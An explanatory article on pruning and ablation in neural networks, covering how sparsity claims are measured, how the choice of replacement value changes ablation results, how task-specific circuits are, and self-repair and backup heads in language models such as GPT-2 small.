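# What pruning and ablation tests show about which parameters matter, and what can be predicted in advance

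## Pruning, ablation and the two kinds of claim

Pruning permanently removes chosen parameters from a neural network, usually to make it smaller or reduce the computation it needs. Ablation switches off part of a network during an experiment to see what changes. Engineers have pruned networks since the late 1980s. In the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab's *Do Neural Networks Really Need to Be So Big?* (2021), Jonathan Frankle gives the best-known result, that a trained network can often lose 90% or more of its parameters and still do its task. Researchers establish this by training a network, deleting part of it and measuring how well the rest performs. Showing that someone can predict which parameters are dispensable requires different evidence.

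### What there is to remove

A neural network uses a long series of multiplications and additions to turn an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output, such as a label or a guess at the next word. Its parameters, or weights, are the numbers it learns in training and uses in these calculations. ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, has over 23 million of them, and OpenAI's language model GPT-3 has up to 175 billion, according to *A Survey on Deep Neural Network Pruning* (Cheng, Zhang and Shi, 2023). The weights stay fixed after training, while the intermediate results of the calculation, called activations, differ for every input.

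Networks do this in layers, and each layer takes the activations of earlier layers as input. In a transformer, the design behind most language models, a layer contains several attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another.

Training starts from random weights and gradually adjusts them to lower the loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the right ones. Since a network can do well on its training examples and badly on others, a fair test needs held-out data, which are examples not used to train the network or choose what to remove.

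Researchers record which weights they remove in a mask, a list of zeros and ones with one entry for each weight. If w is the list of weights and m is the mask, the pruned network has the weights w ⊙ m, where ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry, so a 1 keeps a weight and a 0 deletes it. *Pruning Neural Networks at Initialization* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2020) defines sparsity as the fraction of weights deleted, so a mask that keeps 26,600 of 266,000 weights has a sparsity of 0.9. Most methods build the mask by computing an importance score for every weight and deleting the weights with the lowest scores. In magnitude pruning, the simplest case, the score is the weight's absolute value.

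Unstructured pruning deletes single weights wherever they lie, which leaves tables of numbers of the same shape as before, with holes in them. Structured pruning deletes whole neurons, attention heads or layers, which leaves a smaller network without holes. The 2:4 pattern is a compromise that zeroes at least two of every four consecutive weights, and some NVIDIA chips can exploit it. Zeroing weights does not always make a model faster. In *Small LLMs* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), language models with half their weights zeroed ran at virtually the same speed as complete ones on the Google chips used. At equal sparsity, removing single weights also preserves more of a network's performance than removing layers, so a claim that half a network can be removed is incomplete unless it specifies which kind of part was removed.

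### One operation, two purposes

Allen Newell introduced the word "ablation" to computing when he proposed removing the components of a complex system one at a time to learn what each contributed. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) compares ablation to lesion studies in neuroscience, where researchers infer that a brain region helps to produce a behaviour if damage to it impairs that behaviour. In neural networks, researchers ablate components ranging from single neurons to attention heads and whole layers.

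Hütten, Hölken and colleagues (2025), in *Detection Transformers Under the Knife*, ran an experiment of this sort on three networks that locate objects in photographs. They zeroed between 5% and 50% of the weights in one type of component, choosing the weights at random and repeating each test with 100 different choices. In DETR, the oldest of the three networks, zeroing half the attention weights in the encoder, which processes the image, lowered a measure of how well the predicted boxes overlap the true ones by 39 percentage points. Zeroing half the self-attention weights in the decoder, which produces the boxes, had almost no effect.

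An engineer looking for weights to prune could have run the same test. Hütten and colleagues seem to overstate the difference when they argue that the two kinds of study have such different aims that comparing them makes little sense. They draw a pruning conclusion from their own ablation when they treat the redundancy they found in the decoders of the two newer networks as an opportunity to simplify those models.

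Pruning and ablation still differ in practice. Pruning is permanent, and engineers often retrain the remaining weights to compensate for the ones removed. An ablation normally lasts for one run of the network and leaves everything else unchanged. Ablation also often targets activations, which the experimenter must replace with zero, an average, or the value from another input, and the result can depend on that choice. Engineers usually hope that pruning will change nothing, while researchers usually learn most from an ablation when something breaks. The researchers' question, as *On the Mechanistic Interpretability of Neural Networks for Causality in Bio-statistics* (2025) puts it, is "Is this component necessary for the observed behavior?"

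### The retrospective claim

Either kind of experiment yields a comparison between the full network and the network with a part missing. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) notes that most interpretability studies measure a component's importance by this gap in performance. Let L(w; D) be the loss of a trained network with weights w on data drawn from a distribution D. The loss gap for a mask m is then

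Δ(m) = L(w ⊙ m; D) − L(w; D).

The retrospective claim is that the loss gap is at most a stated tolerance, Δ(m) ≤ ε, for one specific trained network, mask, replacement value, data distribution and metric. If the experimenter replaces activations instead of deleting weights, the first term of Δ(m) is the loss of the network with the replacement in place. If the metric is accuracy, Δ(m) is the drop in accuracy.

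Each item in that list limits the claim, starting with the network. Frankle and colleagues measured how far magnitude pruning could go in four image classifiers before accuracy fell below that of the full network. They could remove 93.1% of the weights from VGG-16 and 96.5% from ResNet-18, but only 73.8% from ResNet-20 and 67.2% from ResNet-50, so the well-known 90% figure holds for two of the four networks.

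Those figures also depend on retraining. After deleting weights, Frankle and colleagues repeated the whole training schedule on the remaining ones, so the network they tested had the mask m but not the weights w. Such a result shows that the remaining weights can be retrained to full accuracy, but not that the deleted weights had contributed nothing. Claims about pruning without retraining tend to be more modest. Cheng and colleagues report that SparseGPT, a method for large language models, removes at least 50% of the weights with a minor loss of accuracy and no retraining. The networks differ, so the figures are not directly comparable, but anyone who quotes a sparsity should say whether the network was retrained.

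### The advance claim, and when to make it

The advance claim concerns a rule as well as a mask. A rule R takes stated information I and returns a mask, R(I), before anyone tries the removal. The claim is that Δ(R(I)) ≤ ε for networks of a stated kind, or for a stated share of them. A removal test then shows whether the prediction was right. Trying many masks on the test data and keeping the best would be a search rather than a prediction.

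So the contents of the information I matter a great deal, and they depend on when the choice is made. For example, a developer might be building a phone app that names plants from photographs.

Before training, she has a network of random weights and a folder of labelled pictures. If she could delete most of the weights now, she would need less computation to train the network as well as to run the app. One method, SNIP, uses a sample of the training pictures to compute each weight's gradient, which is how fast the loss changes as that weight changes. It then deletes the weights whose product with their gradient has the smallest absolute value.

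Early in training, after one evening of a planned fortnight, she might choose which weights to delete. Cheng and colleagues describe a method of this type that uses a short, low-compute period of training to find "Early-Bird tickets", sparse subnetworks that reach accuracy similar to the full network's. But the weights are still changing at this point, and *SPRUNN* (2026), which presents a method for pruning finished networks, objects that a deleted weight might have become significant after further updates. The objection is sensible, but the paper gives it as a reason for a design decision, not as a measured result.

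Most pruning happens after training. Suppose the plant network is finished and too big for the phone. The developer can inspect every final weight, run some pictures through the network and watch its activations, but she hasn't yet seen what a deletion does. Wanda, a method designed for language models, scores each weight by multiplying its absolute value by the size of the activations that reach it over a small sample of data. The score is still an advance prediction because it is computed before any weight is removed, but it depends on the results of training.

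The last opportunity to prune is at run time, separately for each input. A sunflower against a clear sky may need less computation than a fern in dense undergrowth. Run-time pruning predicts which parts of the network each picture needs and skips the rest. This saves time and energy but not storage, because the mask applies only to that picture. The next one may need different parts, so the phone must still store the complete network.

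A result's place on this scale depends on where the mask came from, not on whether the remaining weights are trained. In *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle and Carbin (2018) trained a network, deleted its smallest weights, reset the remaining ones to their original random values and trained those alone. The resulting sparse networks, which they called winning tickets, matched the full network's accuracy. Some writers have classed the method as pruning before training because a winning ticket starts from untrained weights. Cheng and colleagues correctly class it as pruning after training, because the mask comes from a network that has already learned the task. The experiment is therefore retrospective evidence about which weights could have been deleted at the start.

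### What "90% can be removed" leaves open

The lottery ticket result shows that a good mask exists, but not how to know in advance which 90% of the weights to delete. The number of possible masks is enormous. *No Free Prune* (Kumar, Luo and Sellke, 2024) uses a standard formula for the information needed to specify one mask among all those of a given sparsity. At 90% sparsity, this is about 0.47 bits per weight, or roughly 125,000 bits for a small network of 266,000 weights.

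That figure overstates the difficulty of finding an acceptable mask, because many masks may serve equally well. In the VGG-16 and ResNet-18 tests by Frankle and colleagues, deleting a random 20% of the weights before training did no harm. At high sparsities, random deletion is not good enough, and choosing a mask requires information. Kumar and colleagues propose that this information comes from training. On their account, a mask taken from a trained network contains information about the training data, which partly makes up for the deleted parameters. This fits the results so far, in which rules that choose weights before training perform worse than magnitude pruning after training. In his article for the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab, Frankle compares this to calculus, which takes far more effort to learn than to remember.

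Pruning a trained network to a tenth of its size also doesn't show that a network of that size would have learned as well from the start. Frankle and Carbin tested something close to this with the 266,000-weight network, which they trained to read handwritten digits. They kept the masks of their winning tickets but drew new random starting weights. With 21% of the weights remaining, the original ticket reached its lowest validation loss (the loss on data set aside to monitor training) 2.51 times faster than the redrawn version and was half a percentage point more accurate. The two networks had the same size and connections and differed only in their starting weights.

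For language models, the answer depends on what one removes and how much data the small network gets. Xu and colleagues trained a network with the design of Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1-8B on 200 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They pruned half of it by various methods and retrained the result on 50 billion more. For comparison, they trained networks of the same pruned shape from random weights on either the 50 billion tokens or all 250 billion. The table shows average accuracy over eight benchmarks for four of the methods.

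| What the method removes | Pruned, then retrained | From scratch, 50 billion tokens | From scratch, 250 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single weights (Wanda) | 68.1% | 61.6% | 67.2% |
| Single weights (SparseGPT) | 67.5% | 61.9% | 66.3% |
| Channels and attention heads (FLAP) | 66.5% | 57.7% | 65.1% |
| Whole layers (Minitron) | 64.4% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

With 50 billion tokens, training from scratch always did worse than starting from a pruned network. With 250 billion, it overtook the network pruned of half its layers, but the networks pruned of individual weights stayed about one point ahead. Xu and colleagues conclude that training from scratch for long enough can match structured pruning but not the finest-grained sparse pruning. However, FLAP, a structured method, also stayed ahead in their results. The advantage of starting from a pruned network shrank as they removed more parameters.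 It nearly vanished at about 81%, the highest ratio they tried, when both networks had the same 50 billion tokens of training after pruning.

*Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) reports that large pruned models predicted text better than small unpruned models with a similar number of remaining parameters, in one pair from each of two model families. The comparison does not account for the large model's original training. It is useful to someone who already has such a model, but it does not show how well the small one would have done with the same training.

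## What a removal test measures

The loss gap Δ(m), the usual measure of a part's importance, depends on five choices by the experimenter: the value that replaces the part's output, the data, the metric, whether to remove parts one at a time or together, and whether to retrain what remains. Changing one of these choices can change the result for the same part of the same network from vital to negligible.

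### The replacement value

If an experimenter switches off a unit in the middle of a network, the next layer still takes a number from it as input. Zero ablation supplies a zero, and mean ablation supplies the unit's average activation over a dataset. Resample ablation supplies the unit's activation on another input, drawn at random. Optimal ablation, which Maximilian Li and Lucas Janson propose in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, supplies whichever constant harms the network's performance least.

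Suppose a unit outputs 10 on average, with a variance of 0.01, and the next layer subtracts 10 from whatever it receives. The unit's output is then 10 + e, where e averages zero and varies from input to input, so the next layer's result is e. The table shows how each replacement changes that result, where e′ is the value of e on a different input.

| Replacement | Next layer receives | Next layer's result | Average squared error |
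|---|---|---|---|
| None (full network) | 10 + e | e | 0 |
| Zero | 0 | −10 | 100.01 |
| Mean | 10 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Resample | 10 + e′ | e′ | 0.02 |
| Optimal | 10 | 0 | 0.01 |

Under zero ablation, the result is off by 10 + e, and the squared error averages 100 + 0.01. Under resampling, it is off by e′ − e, and the squared error averages 0.01 + 0.01 because both terms vary.

Zero ablation makes the unit look vital, while the other methods make it look negligible. The unit carries very little information about the input. Nearly all the damage under zero ablation occurs because a subtraction that normally cancels the unit's output still happens after that output is removed. Even a small error at this point can be harmful, depending on what later layers do with it. If they multiplied the result by 100, every squared error in the table would grow 10,000-fold, and even mean ablation would produce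 an error of 100.

The choice between zero and mean ablation also matters to engineers. In a transformer, the attention heads and the MLP blocks (groups of neurons that process each position in the text separately) all add their outputs to a running total. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo, 2024) points out that zero ablation of a head or block is therefore equivalent to deleting it, while mean ablation is equivalent to replacing it with a constant. A developer who only deletes the unit in the example gets an error of 100.01. If she also changes the next layer to subtract 0 instead of 10, the error is 0.01 and she saves almost as much computation.

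An experimenter can also choose the other input deliberately instead of drawing it at random. In counterfactual ablation, the replacement value comes from a near copy of the original prompt that lacks the information of interest, such as the same sentence with different names. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, compares this swap with removal in an idealized network whose parts add up. Swapping a part's value changes the result in proportion to the difference between its values on the two prompts, while removing the part changes the result in proportion to its whole value on the original prompt.

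Zeroing a unit and swapping in its output from another input can have very different effects, and either effect can be the larger one. If the unit in the example outputs 9.9 on one input and 10.1 on another, a swap changes what the next layer receives by 0.2, while zeroing changes it by about 10. If a unit outputs 0 on the current input and 8 on the other, zeroing changes nothing, while a swap changes what the next layer receives by 8. A researcher who reports that a part "matters" should therefore say which experiment she ran.

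### Data, metric, grouping and retraining

Li and Janson tested GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, on two tasks that show the effect of the data. One task is to complete sentences such as "The conflict started in 1812 and ended in 18" with a later year. The other, indirect object identification, is to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" with the right name. Resample ablation did relatively little damage on the first task and much more on the second, partly because of how the researchers wrote the prompts. The prompts about years all follow one template, so an activation from another prompt still fits its surroundings. The prompts about names differ in structure and length, so a resampled activation may belong to a different kind of word.

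The metric can compare the damaged network with the correct answers or with the full network's own answers. Li and Janson use the second comparison, measured by KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of predicted probabilities are identical and grows as they differ. They imagine a network that computes a good answer and then adds noise that changes individual predictions but leaves the average loss the same. The part that adds the noise has a gap of zero when measured against the correct answers but a positive gap when measured against the network's own answers. An engineer could delete that part, but a researcher explaining this particular network has to account for it.

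Removing parts one at a time is simple, but it can miss redundancy. Kadem and Zheng (2026) point out in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* that two heads that do the same job can each look dispensable when removed alone. Testing every combination is impractical even in GPT-2 small, whose 144 attention heads and 12 MLP blocks allow 156 single removals, 12,090 pairs and more than 10⁴⁶ possible sets. Some researchers use Shapley values, a weighted average of a part's effect across many different sets, to give each part one score that allows for redundancy, though the score doesn't predict the effect of removing a particular set.

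García-Carrasco and colleagues remove parts of GPT-2 small cumulatively, starting at the last layer and ablating one head at a time, and optionally MLP blocks. If an ablation raises the KL divergence by less than a set threshold, they delete the part permanently before testing the next. They therefore test each part in a network that lacks the parts already deleted, so the order can affect the result. The method cut the number of parameters by up to 82.77% without retraining, but the remaining networks only had to perform one narrow task.

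Retraining a pruned network, as Frankle and colleagues did, can hide how much the original network relied on the removed part. In the example of the unit that outputs 10, changing one number in the next layer undid most of the damage, and with more retraining other units might learn to supply e as well. Li and Janson therefore hold everything fixed except the value of the ablated part.

### Optimal ablation

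Li and Janson define importance by the best performance that the network could have achieved without the part. They allow any replacement that carries no information about the current input, and choose the constant with the lowest loss. Let M(X) be the full network's output on an input X, and let M(X; a) be its output with the part's activation set to a. The optimal constant is

a* = argmin over a of E[ℓ(M(X; a), M(X))],

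where ℓ measures how far apart the two outputs are and E is the average over inputs from the task.

Li and Janson want the least harmful constant because a replacement can do damage in two ways. It can delete information the network needs, and it can insert false information, which they call spoofing. In their example, a network has to distinguish two inputs and relies entirely on one part to do it. If the part's information vanished, the network should give each of the two labels a probability of one half, for a loss of about 0.69. If the experimenter instead inserts the part's value from the other input, the network puts all its probability on the wrong label and the loss is infinite. The network loses the same information in both cases, so the extra loss comes from spoofing.

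Optimal ablation, which sets the part to the constant a*, has the smallest gap of any replacement that is independent of the input. To prove this, let g(a) be the average loss with the part set to a. By definition, g(a*) is the lowest value of g. Zero ablation has loss g(0), and mean ablation has loss g(a) with a set to the mean, so neither loss can be lower than g(a*). Resample ablation draws a at random, independently of the current input, so its loss is an average of g(a) over many values of a. That average can't be lower than g(a*) either. Any excess over the gap of optimal ablation comes from spoofing.

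In practice there is no formula for a*, so Li and Janson start from the mean and adjust it by gradient descent, the step-by-step search also used to train networks. When the output depends linearly on the part and the loss is squared error, as in the example with the unit that outputs 10, the mean is already optimal.

The guarantee doesn't cover counterfactual ablation, whose replacement depends on the input, and it holds only for the chosen task and metric. A gradient search may stop short of the true minimum. Li and Janson concede that even the best constant can pass false information to later layers if every value of the part normally carries a definite meaning. They also concede that the search might activate a route through the network that isn't normally used for the task. They think this is unlikely for complex tasks because dormant duplicates would waste capacity. This seems the weakest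 step in their case, since other researchers have found backup components that take over after an ablation.

In their main comparison, Li and Janson ablated each of GPT-2 small's 156 components (heads and MLP blocks) on the task with the names. They used counterfactual ablation as a reference because its near-copy prompts reduce spoofing. For each method, the table gives the average gap; for the median component, the gap under optimal ablation as a share of the gap under that method; and how closely the method's ranking of the components matches the counterfactual ranking, where 1 is a perfect match.

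| Replacement | Average gap | Optimal gap as a share of this one | Rank correlation with counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

Optimal ablation has the lowest gap because it is defined to minimize it, so the size of the difference is more informative. For the median component, using the optimal constant instead of the mean removes about two thirds of the gap, and using it instead of zero removes nearly nine tenths. The rank correlations are better evidence for the method, because it isn't defined to agree with counterfactual ablation. They also show that the replacement value affects which components look important as well as how important they look.

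The same holds when researchers remove many parts at once. Interpretability researchers often look for a circuit, a small subset of a network's parts that they claim carries out a particular task, and test it by ablating everything else. Li and Janson count 32,491 connections between the components of GPT-2 small. When they left 1,000 intact, the best circuits they found for the task with the names had a gap 32% lower under optimal ablation than under counterfactual ablation, 62% lower than under mean ablation and 88% lower than under resampling. A researcher who used resampling would conclude that the task needs a much larger part of the network.

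Li and Janson also found that the replacement affects where a network seems to store a fact. They gave GPT-2-XL, a larger model, prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of" and ablated the subject's name. Then they restored the original activations a few layers at a time and measured how much of the correct answer's lost probability returned. When they ablated the name with random noise, an established method, restoring the best group of five attention layers recovered 20.2%. With an optimal constant, the best group, layers 30 to 34, recovered 42.6%. Groups centred on layers 15 to 23 recovered an average of 7.0% with noise and 1.7% with the constant. The fact therefore looked more spread out across layers with noise than with the constant.

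### States the network never normally enters

A common objection to ablation is that it puts a network into a state that never occurs in normal use, so the result may be poor evidence of how the network normally works. The unit in the example has a standard deviation of 0.1, so setting it to zero moves it 100 standard deviations from its average. Later layers were not trained on such a value and could respond to it in any way.

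Subtler interventions have the same problem. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) examines three popular methods, one of which only shifts activations along a single average direction. All three produced activations that differed from natural ones more than natural ones differed from each other. This happened even when the interventions changed the network's behaviour as the researchers intended, so getting the intended output doesn't prove that the internal state was normal.

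Li and Janson reply that the objection, taken strictly, would rule out almost every experiment on a network's internal parts. The other neurons in a layer usually determine a neuron's value almost exactly, so changing any one of them creates a combination that never occurs naturally. They argue that experimenters should worry instead about spoofing, in which a replacement value makes later layers respond as if the network had received a different input. Even a natural value can do this if it belongs to another input. An unnatural value is harmless if later layers respond to it as they would to the original. Avoiding spoofing is a more useful standard than naturalness, but it is harder to check, because optimal ablation reduces spoofing without showing how much remains.

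One alternative is to make zero a normal value by training the network with dropout. This common technique switches off units at random during training, so later layers learn to work without them. Li and Janson accept that zero ablation then measures more accurately. However, it is measuring a different network, because dropout tends to make a network spread each job over many parts.

Counterfactual ablation keeps the replacement activation close to normal, but it needs suitable pairs of prompts. Names are easy to exchange, but pairing "Paris is a city in the country of" with "Paris is not a city in the country of" is harder because the extra word "not" shifts everything after it by one position. Some newer methods ablate parameters directly, so they need no replacement activation.

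How much the objection matters depends on the result. If a network still performs well with a part set to zero, its unusual state is no reason to doubt that the part can be removed, since an engineer intends to run the pruned network in that state. If performance collapses, the cause may be mostly the unusual value rather than the lost information.

### What follows when removal does harm

If the harm is real and doesn't come from the replacement, researchers can fairly conclude that the network needs the part for the task, at least under the conditions of the test. The test doesn't show that the part is specific to that task, because removing it might damage every other task as well. It also doesn't show what the part does. To establish that, researchers have to explain what the part computes and how the rest of the network uses the result.

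In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording illustrated the difference with a system that people already understood. They applied neuroscience methods to a simulation of the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Another team had mapped the chip's 3,510 transistors from microscope photographs, and the simulation was accurate enough to run classic video games. Jonas and Kording removed one transistor at a time and checked whether each of three games would still start.

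Some transistors were essential for one game but not for the other two. No transistor in the chip is specific to a particular game, though. Each performs a simple operation, such as helping to add two binary digits, and removing it stops only one game if the other two happen not to use that operation. A fourth game might well have needed the same transistor. The experiment correctly identified which transistors each game needed, but a researcher who got the same results from a brain might wrongly conclude that she had found a part whose function was to run Donkey Kong.

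A chip is deliberately designed, and a trained network might be organized differently. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) tested whether circuits in language models are specific to their tasks. They used five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters and six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, the task with the names, a question about the colours of objects, and an easy and a hard set of science questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they estimated how much each part of the model contributed to the answer and took the top 10% as that example's circuit. The task's circuit consisted of the parts that appeared in at least half of the example circuits.

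Li and Subramani then set the task's circuit to zero and measured accuracy on 200 held-out examples. Removing any large group of parts is likely to do some harm, so they compared the result with that of removing a random group from outside the circuit, matched for size and type of part. To measure specificity, they took the loss of accuracy from removing the task's own circuit and subtracted the average loss from removing the other tasks' circuits. They ran these tests on whole components (heads and MLP blocks) and then on individual neurons in the MLP blocks, using two methods of estimating contributions, EAP-IG and RelP.

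| | Components, EAP-IG | Components, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit (median) | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Extra harm compared with the random group (share of original accuracy) | 56% | 11% | 49% | 50% |
| Extra harm compared with other tasks' circuits (percentage points) | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |

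The component circuits were consistent from one example to the next but barely specific to their tasks, since removing another task's circuit did about as much harm as removing the task's own. The neuron circuits were much more specific, but few neurons recurred from one example to the next. Li and Subramani found the same pattern when they repeated the tests with mean ablation, so it doesn't depend on using zero ablation.

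The 56% figure needs some caution. Under EAP-IG, the circuit for addition in Llama-3.2-3B contains all 28 MLP blocks, and in Gemma 2 2B a typical example's circuit for addition contains about 24 of 26. That leaves too few blocks outside the circuit to form a random group of the same size and type. It also limits how specific the circuits can be, since any two sets of 24 blocks out of 26 share at least 22. The RelP circuits contain a larger share of attention heads in most cases, and for them the extra harm compared with the random group was only 11%. The evidence that component circuits aren't specific to their tasks is therefore stronger than the evidence that the tasks depend on them more than on random groups.

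Li and Subramani also separated the components that two tasks share from those that belong to only one. For most tasks, removing the exclusive components harmed the other tasks at least as much as their own. The exception was addition, where removing them eliminated 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. The addition result is good evidence of specificity among these six tasks, though, as with the three video games, a wider range of tasks could change that conclusion.

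Even then, researchers still have to find out what the parts do. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to the circuits of all six tasks. Li and Subramani examined the three attention heads among them. One directed 7.9 times as much attention to the marker at the beginning of the text as to the prompt itself, and the other two attended to the relevant words whatever the task. Li and Subramani suggest that the other 14 components, all MLP blocks, do general work such as storing facts, but they leave that analysis to future research.

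The components that matter can also differ between examples of the same task. Li and Subramani repeated their tests on Gemma 2 2B with sparse features, which are activation patterns that a separate network learns to pick out. In the task with the names, they removed the 256 features that recurred in at least half of the examples, and accuracy stayed at 100%. When they instead removed the top-scoring 10% of features for each example, the probability of the correct name fell by a factor of more than 100,000. They conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name vary between prompts. A removal test with a single mask for the whole task would have missed the features that select the name.

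## Why a part can be removable and still matter

The effect of removing one part of a network can depend on which other parts are present. A part can therefore have a loss gap of zero even though the network relies on it. This can happen with as few as two parts.

In the first example, parts a and b both output 1, and the network outputs the smaller of 1 and a + b, which gives the correct output of 1. Removing either part leaves the output correct because the other still supplies a 1, but removing both reduces it to 0. In the second example, the network adds two contributions, +3 and −3, to get the correct output of 0. Removing either one puts the output off by 3, but removing both leaves it at 0, so an engineer could delete the pair but not one part alone.

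Shapley values, which come from game theory, measure how much each part reduces the loss when all the parts are removed and then added back one at a time. A part's Shapley value is its average reduction over all possible orders. In the first example, with squared error as the loss, part a reduces the loss from 1 to 0 if it is added first and changes nothing if it is added second, so its value is 0.5. In the second, the +3 raises the loss from 0 to 9 if it is added first and lowers it from 9 to 0 if it is added second, so its value is 0.

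| | Duplicates: min(1, a + b) | Cancelling parts: +3 and −3 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss gap from removing either part alone | 0 | 9 |
| Loss gap from removing both | 1 | 0 |
| Interaction (joint gap minus the two single gaps) | 1 | −18 |
| Shapley value of each part | 0.5 | 0 |

Adding up the effects of removing each part alone gives the wrong total for both pairs. The duplicates' Shapley values of 0.5 correctly show that they have an effect together. However, the cancelling parts each score 0, even though deleting only one of them would raise the loss to 9. Shapley values always add up to the effect of removing everything, so they divide a joint effect among the parts without showing which part can be removed. They also depend on what is measured, and using the output instead of the loss would give the cancelling parts values of +3 and −3.

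A part is strictly unused only if removing it changes nothing, no matter which other parts are also missing. Removing it alone tests only the case where all the other parts are in place.

### Self-repair in language models

GPT-2 small contains parts that are close to duplicates. In the task with the names, three attention heads called name movers help write the right name into the output. Researchers measure their effect by the margin, which is the right name's raw score (or logit) minus the wrong name's. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that ablating all three name movers lowered the margin only from 2.57 to 2.29. Eight other heads, called backup name movers, made up for much of the loss. Ablating the backups along with the name movers did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

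Kevin Wang and colleagues (2023) discovered the backup heads. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues explain in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) that finding them required ablating whole groups of heads, guided by prior hypotheses about what the heads did. Wang and colleagues counted a head as a backup if its direct effect on the margin passed a 2% threshold after the name movers were removed. Only four of the eight backups behaved much like name movers.

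In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter Google DeepMind model. They gave it factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played, and measured each layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is how much the layer's own output adds to the score of the predicted word. The ablation effect is how far that score falls when they replace the layer's output with its output on another prompt. For most prompts and layers, the ablation effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large because ablation also deprives later layers of their input.

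In McGrath and colleagues' examples, ablating one attention layer made a later attention layer contribute more. MLP layers near the end of the network, which normally lower the predicted word's score, also lowered it less. This is called the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when it lost one. The model was trained without dropout, so the effect can't be explained by dropout training a network to cope with missing units.

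Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured self-repair after ablating single heads on general text. They defined it as the change in the correct word's logit minus the change in the ablated head's direct effect on that logit. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. They found self-repair after ablating many of the later heads in several model families, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly from word to word. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so the network did better on that word without the head.

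Even heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B showed self-repair, although no later head or MLP block could compensate for them. Part of the explanation is LayerNorm, a step that divides the network's running total by a measure of its size, S. If removing a head shrinks S to S′, the division amplifies everything that remains. When nothing else changes, the logit changes by

(S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in the head's direct effect.

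Suppose the original logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The first term is +0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5. Under the formula, the 0.29 difference counts as self-repair, though no other part has taken over the head's work. Rushing and Nanda estimate that LayerNorm may account for 30% of self-repair, but they consider self-repair as a whole too noisy to have a single clear explanation.

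### Finding the backups

Ablating a backup head that contributes nothing while the main heads work produces the same loss gap as ablating a head that never does anything. Gong and colleagues prove that this problem extends to activations and gradients. They construct a network in which a dormant backup and an idle part have identical activations, gradients and ablation effects as long as the network is intact, so no score computed from these quantities can tell them apart.

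Their method, Conditional Co-Ablation, therefore measures each head twice. If S is the set of main heads, the score of another head u is

(effect of ablating u when S is already gone) − (effect of ablating u when S is present).

The effect is the size of the change in the network's predictions, with more likely words counting for more. In the example of the duplicates, ablating b has no effect while a is present and an effect of 1 once a is gone, so b scores 1. Idle parts and parts that matter equally in both cases score 0, so the method specifically identifies parts that become more important. With a larger S, the change in u's effect includes its interactions with every combination of the removed heads, so the experimenter doesn't need to measure them separately.

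Gong and colleagues removed the three name movers from GPT-2 small and ranked the other 141 heads. They scored each ranking by its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup head. An AUC of 0.5 is chance.

| How the heads were ranked | AUC |
|---|---|
| Ablation in the intact network | 0.603 |
| Best gradient-based score in the intact network | 0.665 |
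| Ablation after removing the name movers | 0.758 |
| Difference between the two ablations (Conditional Co-Ablation) | 0.941 |

At an AUC of 0.603, about 53 of the 133 other heads rank above the average backup head, compared with about 8 at 0.941. The result depends on which three heads are removed. When Gong and colleagues removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the AUC fell to about 0.40.

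Part of the agreement is built in, because Wang and colleagues had identified the backups by what they did after the name movers were removed. A second experiment is better evidence that the method finds heads that do the repairing. Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and held the eight top-ranked heads at their outputs from the intact network, so that they couldn't respond. The margin fell by a further 0.90. Holding the eight documented backups instead lowered the margin by 0.57, and holding eight random heads lowered it by 0.27, with a wide error range.

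The method worked less well elsewhere. Across 12 further tests on four kinds of head, the average rank correlation between the score and the amount of repair was only 0.123. In eight other language models, the heads it selected did more than random heads to complete a circuit, but they outperformed a stronger comparison set in only five of the eight.

The method also needs someone to supply S, so it can't find the backups of a head that nobody suspected was important. It finds the known backups by removing the main heads and observing what happens. The increase from 0.603 to 0.941 came from further removal tests, so it doesn't show that anyone could have identified the backups in advance.

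### Backups or counterweights

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that some units in later layers constantly oppose the main part, in proportion to its signal. On their account, removing the signal also removes the opposition, so the network loses less than the main part had contributed. They call these units counterweights, and argue that nothing switches on when the main part fails, contrary to what the word "backup" suggests.

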